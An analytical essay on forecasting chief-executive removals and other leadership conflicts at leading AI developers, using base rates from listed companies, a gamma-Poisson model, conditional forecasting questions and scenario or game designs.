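Listed companies are a better comparison for the leading AI developers than start-ups are. Amazon and Google's parent company are already in the S&P 1500, Anthropic now has public shareholders, and OpenAI is worth more than almost any company in the index. Start-ups tend to replace founders after finishing a product or raising money, a pattern that STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024) calls the "paradox of entrepreneurial success." AI developers have raised enormous sums, but their investors often have less power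 than an ordinary start-up's. Microsoft, for example, appoints none of OpenAI's directors.

Being a founder makes only a small difference to the risk of being forced out of a listed company. Jenter and Lewellen put forced exits at 2.5% a year for founders and 3.1% for others, a gap that could be due to chance. Legal control matters more. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Elon Musk, so his risk of removal by the board is close to zero, whatever the average rate is.

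Fast growth does not fully protect founder-CEOs from being replaced. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Chen (2021) studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and found that replacement was more likely at both the worst and the best performers.

### Combining the research with the AI cases

The research covers many companies that are unlike OpenAI, and the history of AI developers is too short to give a reliable rate on its own. A gamma-Poisson model combines the research with that history.

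The Poisson part describes events that happen at random. If removals occur at a rate of λ per company-year, the chance of none in t company-years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The gamma part describes uncertainty about λ. Its two parameters are *a*, which works like a count of past events, and *b*, which works like the number of company-years over which they happened. The average estimate of λ is *a* ÷ *b*.

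Before seeing new data, the model gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ).

The probability of then seeing k events in t company-years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ).

This has the same form as before, so the forecaster only has to add the new events to a and the new company-years to b. The chance of at least one event in the next T company-years is

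1 − (b ÷ (b + T))^a.

Suppose that a forecaster treats the research as worth 1 event in 25 company-years and that AI developers have had 1 event in 30. The combined rate is 2 ÷ 55, or about 3.6% a year. For five developers over three years, which makes 15 company-years, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (55 ÷ 70)² ≈ 38%.

If the forecaster knew the rate was exactly 3.6%, the answer would be 42%. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the answer because, if the true rate is low, it is low in all 15 company-years.

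The real counts are close to these illustrative ones. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had about 27.5 company-years between January 2018 and early December 2026, counting Anthropic from 2021 and xAI from 2023. In that time one board, OpenAI's, voted to remove its chief executive. The research on listed companies suggests one removal in 28 to 33 company-years, so 1 in 30 is a reasonable starting point. Combining that starting point with the developers' own record gives a rate of 3.5% a year and a 37% chance of at least one removal among five developers over three years.

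The answer depends heavily on the definition of the event:

| Event | Starting point | Cases at the four AI developers | Combined yearly rate | Chance of at least one among five developers in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal that lasts at least 90 days | 1 in 30 company-years | 0 | 1.7% | 21% |
| Board votes to remove the chief executive | 1 in 30 | 1 | 3.5% | 37% |
| Chief executive leaves for any reason, even briefly | 3.5 in 30 | 1 | 7.8% | 65% |
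| Any leadership conflict | 1 in 5 (a guess) | 9 | 31% | 98% |

The nine conflicts are two staff protests at Google, one staff revolt at Anthropic, the co-founders' departures from xAI in early 2026, and five episodes at OpenAI: Musk's exit, the exit of Anthropic's founders, the 2023 board fight, the 2024 safety resignations, and the 2026 revolt. No study gives a base rate for such a mixed group, so the starting point is a guess that should carry little weight. A forecast that some leadership conflict will occur is almost certain to be right but contains very little information.

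One case is little evidence, so the model's 95% range for the yearly rate of votes to remove a chief executive is wide, from 0.4% to 9.7%. Giving the research a tenth of the weight, or ten times as much, moves the three-year chance only between 36% and 39%, because the rates from the research and the AI record happen to be almost the same.

The choice of companies and dates matters more. People study OpenAI's governance partly because its board dismissed Altman, so a count that includes 2023 is likely to overstate the risk. There are two simple checks:

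- **Add quieter companies.** Ten more developers with three years each and no removals would lower the three-year chance to 27%.
- **Start the count after the famous event.** The four developers had about 12 company-years between Altman's return and early December 2026, with no removal. Using only those years gives 26%.

A forecaster could reasonably start anywhere between 25% and 40%. The calculations that follow use 37% because it comes from the most complete count, but it is near the top of that range.

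### Warning signs and shared shocks

An average rate is a poor guide to a company that is visibly in trouble. Jenter and Lewellen measured turnover after three kinds of bad news. Their figures for how many chief executives left, and how many of those exits were forced, can be multiplied to give a yearly rate of forced exit:

| Situation | All exits per year | Share forced | Forced exits per year |
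|---|---|---|---|
| After corporate misconduct | 21% | 49% | About 10% |
| Activist investor takes a stake above 5% | 18% | 43% | About 8% |
| Large investors sell heavily | 17% | 43% | About 7% |
| Other years | 12% | About 22% | About 2.6% |

These signs multiplied the risk of a forced exit by roughly three or four. Jenter and Lewellen caution that investors may sell or campaign because a company is doing badly, so the increase does not measure the effect of the investors' actions. The signs can still be useful for prediction if the forecaster does not adjust again for the same bad performance. Jenter and Lewellen found no significant increase when performance was very strong. Since the leading AI developers have grown extremely fast, a factor of three is probably safer than four.

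A forecaster who raises the rate for troubled companies has to lower it for the others. Suppose a warning sign is present in a fifth of company-years and triples the risk. If the average is 3.5%, the rate r without the sign satisfies

0.8 × r + 0.2 × 3r = 3.5%,

which gives r = 2.5%. A company with the sign then has a 7.5% risk. Multiplying the average by three would wrongly give 10.5%.

Nobody has measured such factors for the signs that were present at OpenAI before the 2023 vote, and they would not all work in the same way:

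- **Vacant board seats** can reduce the number of votes needed for a removal. They are a stronger warning if directors are deadlocked over whom to appoint.
- **A pending share sale** gives employees a reason to defend the chief executive. It says more about whether a removal would last than about whether directors would attempt one.
- **Senior exits** may reveal distrust of the chief executive, but they can also remove the people most likely to act on it.

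Unless there is evidence that the signs are independent, it is better to make one adjustment for the whole group than a separate one for each sign. Doubling the risk for each of three signs would raise a 2.5% risk to 20%, although all three might have the same cause.

Some shocks affect many companies at once. Gentry and colleagues' yearly counts ranged from 34 dismissals in 2003 to 73 in 2008, during the financial crisis. If dismissals were independent and their rate never changed, the variance of these counts should be close to their average of 54, but it is 89. The Conference Board (2016) also found that dismissals fell from 40% of successions in 2002 to 13.2% in 2005.

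AI developers probably have more shared risk than companies in general, because they compete for the same researchers and face the same fears about the technology. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic. General turnover data won't show this kind of shock. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 101 chief executive departures at companies in the world's largest stock indices in the first half of 2026, the lowest first-half total in nine years.

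A simple way to model shared shocks is to divide years into bad and normal ones. Suppose one year in five is bad and has a 10% risk of removal at each company, while normal years have a risk of about 1.9%. The average is still 3.5%. For five developers in a single year, the results are:

| | Chance of at least one removal | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same 3.5% risk every year | 16.3% | 1.1% |
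| Bad and normal years | 15.4% | 1.9% |

Shared shocks slightly reduce the chance of at least one removal, because they cluster removals in fewer years. They matter most for plans that need several companies to stay stable at once, such as a joint agreement to slow down.

### Adding the effects

Suppose that developers have jointly promised to pause under certain conditions. A forecaster thinks they have a 50% chance of weakening the promise if one of their boards removes its chief executive, and a 30% chance otherwise. These numbers are invented, and the evidence on real effects is strong for only a few of the past cases. With the illustrative 38% chance of a conflict, the overall forecast is

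0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 30% = 37.6%.

Someone who ignored leadership conflict would forecast 30%. The researched rate of 37% gives almost the same result, 37.4%. Timing can reduce the forecast further, since a removal late in the third year may leave too little time for a change of policy. If only removals in the first two years count, the forecast is 35.5%.

The adjustment is much smaller for a forecast about one company's promise. The chance that a particular developer's board removes its chief executive within three years is about 10%, so the forecast rises from 30% to 32%. Using the 37% figure for a question about one company would be a serious error.

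The error from leaving a conflict out is its probability multiplied by the difference it makes:

| Chance of a conflict | Conflict adds 2 percentage points | Conflict adds 20 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (one developer, three years) | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| 37% (five developers, three years) | 0.7 points | 7.4 points |

A leadership conflict changes the forecast much only if it is both fairly likely and consequential. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this principle in *Conditional Trees* to find good questions about AI risk. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds, and required each event to be at least 10% likely. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those based on the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. Only eight forecasters rated the questions,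 so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give a formula for how informative an event is. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability x,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Entropy is 1 at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and 0 when the outcome is certain. If an event has probability q, the value of learning whether it happens is

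H(overall forecast) − q × H(forecast if it happens) − (1 − q) × H(forecast if it does not).

Learning whether any of the five boards removes its leader would eliminate about 3% of the uncertainty about the joint promise, while learning whether one company's board does so would eliminate just over 1% of the uncertainty about that company's own promise. An event can still deserve a contingency plan when knowing about it would do little to improve an average forecast, particularly if it could lead to something as large as a merger between two developers.

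#### Association and cause

Ewens and Marx found that start-ups that replaced a founder did worse than others, but this simple comparison is misleading. Investors often replace founders because a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in the enforcement of non-compete agreements in 14 states, which made it easier or harder to hire a replacement for reasons unrelated to a particular start-up's prospects. On this evidence, replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely.

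If removals tend to occur at companies about to weaken their promises anyway, an outside forecaster can still use a removal as a sign of that weakening without knowing what caused it. A director deciding whether to dismiss someone needs to know what the dismissal itself would change. The forecaster and the director may therefore need different estimates from the same data.

#### Counting a conflict twice

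The calculation is wrong if the 30% already includes past conflicts. Suppose it comes from a record of how often developers weakened their promises, in years with and without removals. It is then an overall forecast, not a forecast for quiet years. If a removal adds 20 percentage points and has a 37% chance, the forecast for a quiet period is

30% − 0.37 × 20 = 22.6%,

and the forecast after a removal is 42.6%. The overall forecast stays at 30%.

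The same problem arises with trends in AI capabilities. Suppose each leadership conflict delays a developer by two weeks. Nine conflicts in 27.5 company-years would have delayed developers by about two-thirds of a week per company-year, and the measured trend already includes that delay. A forecaster should subtract more time only for conflicts beyond the past rate. If conflicts became twice as common, the forecaster should subtract another two-thirds of a week per company-year.

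### Writing conditional questions

Forecasting platforms can collect the probabilities for the model. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains how users can link two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. The pair shows when people agree about how likely each event is but disagree about the connection between them, a possibility that *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs* points out.

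A useful pair for Anthropic would be:

- **Parent:** Will Anthropic's board vote to remove its chief executive between 1 January and 30 June 2027?
- **Child:** Between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2028, will Anthropic remove its promise to delay highly capable models when it is clearly ahead, or add an exception to it?

The child question starts after the parent question ends, so it covers the same 18 months whether or not a removal happens. Forecasters would compare Anthropic's policy with the text in force on 30 June 2027. This misses any change a new leader makes before July, but it keeps forecasters from counting a policy change that came before the removal as a result of it.

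The parent also needs rules for awkward cases. A vote should count even if the board reverses it a few days later. Death, illness and planned succession should not count. A resignation should count only if the company, an official filing or sworn testimony confirms that directors demanded it. Without this rule, people could argue indefinitely about whether it was really a dismissal.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against questions whose answer may become public only after they resolve. That could happen here, since much of the best evidence on OpenAI's 2023 board fight emerged in court more than two years later. The question could therefore resolve on what is public by the end of 2027. Its title should then refer to a "publicly confirmed" removal, because Metaculus' *Question Writing* advises that a title should match the resolution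 conditions, with the finer details in the fine print.

Other kinds of conflict need a substitute that outsiders can observe. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* accepts such substitutes if they give substantial information about the real subject. For AI developers, these would be workable:

| Conflict | What would count | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's departure over a disagreement | A co-founder leaves and joins or starts another AI developer within a year | Includes friendly moves; misses founders who quarrel and retire |
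| Staff revolt | At least 500 employees, or 5% of staff if that is fewer, sign a letter with a demand for their own company | Misses small protests by influential people |
| Board fight | Directors vote to remove the chief executive | Misses failed attempts and secret pressure |

The staff revolt rule would count Google's protests of 2018 and 2026 and the OpenAI letter of 2023. It would exclude the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, because the signatories addressed the US government.

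If forecasters predict what will happen both with and without a leader's removal, only one of the two predictions can ever be scored because, as Dai and colleagues point out, we never observe both outcomes. At a rate of 3.5% a year, a forecast of what follows a removal at one particular company could be tested about once every 29 years. Asking the same question about five developers shortens the wait to about six years. Questions about staff letters would resolve sooner and could show whether forecasters have any skill at predicting the effects of conflict.

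The probabilities should also be consistent with each other. If forecasters think a leader has a 10% chance of being removed, and that the developer has a 50% chance of weakening a promise if that happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't, their overall probability that the promise is weakened should be 32%. If they put it at 40%, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

AI models can suggest further questions, but someone should check them. Dai and colleagues had eight models write intermediate questions for 293 Polymarket contracts, then measured how far prices moved when those questions resolved. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, narrowly beat a baseline that picked times at random, though newer models may do better.

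### Scenario branches and game roles

A scenario writer can add leadership conflict as a short branch just before an important decision. In *AI 2027*, for example, the board of the fictional developer OpenBrain could dismiss the chief executive in September 2027, a month before the committee votes on its dangerous model. The branch would have to settle a few practical matters:

1. Who takes over that day, and can they control the company's models and computing power?
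2. Do the researchers stay, and has a rival or supplier offered to hire them?
3. Does the board reverse its decision within a week?
4. Who attends the October vote, and does the result change?

The writer can leave the conflict out if the vote comes out the same way in every version, and can attach a probability if it doesn't. With a 37% chance of a removal among five developers over three years, and an assumed 30% chance that the board reverses it, the chance of a removal followed by a return is about 11%.

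To make a leadership conflict possible in a simulation game, organisers could divide each company into four roles:

- **The chief executive** wants to stay in charge and can propose new directors.
- **An independent director** has a vote and some private evidence about a safety problem.
- **The head of research** wants a particular project to survive and can take a team to a rival.
- **The main computing supplier** wants to protect its investment and can offer jobs to the staff.

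Each player needs a personal score as well as a score for the company. The director's evidence should be incomplete, so that the others can reasonably doubt it.

Organisers who want chief executives to be removed at a realistic rate can use dice. They can roll two dice for each company once per game-year and remove the chief executive on a double six, which has a 1 in 36 (2.8%) chance. With five companies and three game-years, about a third of games would include at least one removal. Organisers who mainly want to study the consequences can put a removal into every game, but they cannot then use the number of removals to estimate how likely one is. They can still record how often the chief executive returns, which promises survive, and whether players who know the story of OpenAI's board behave more cautiously than those who do not.
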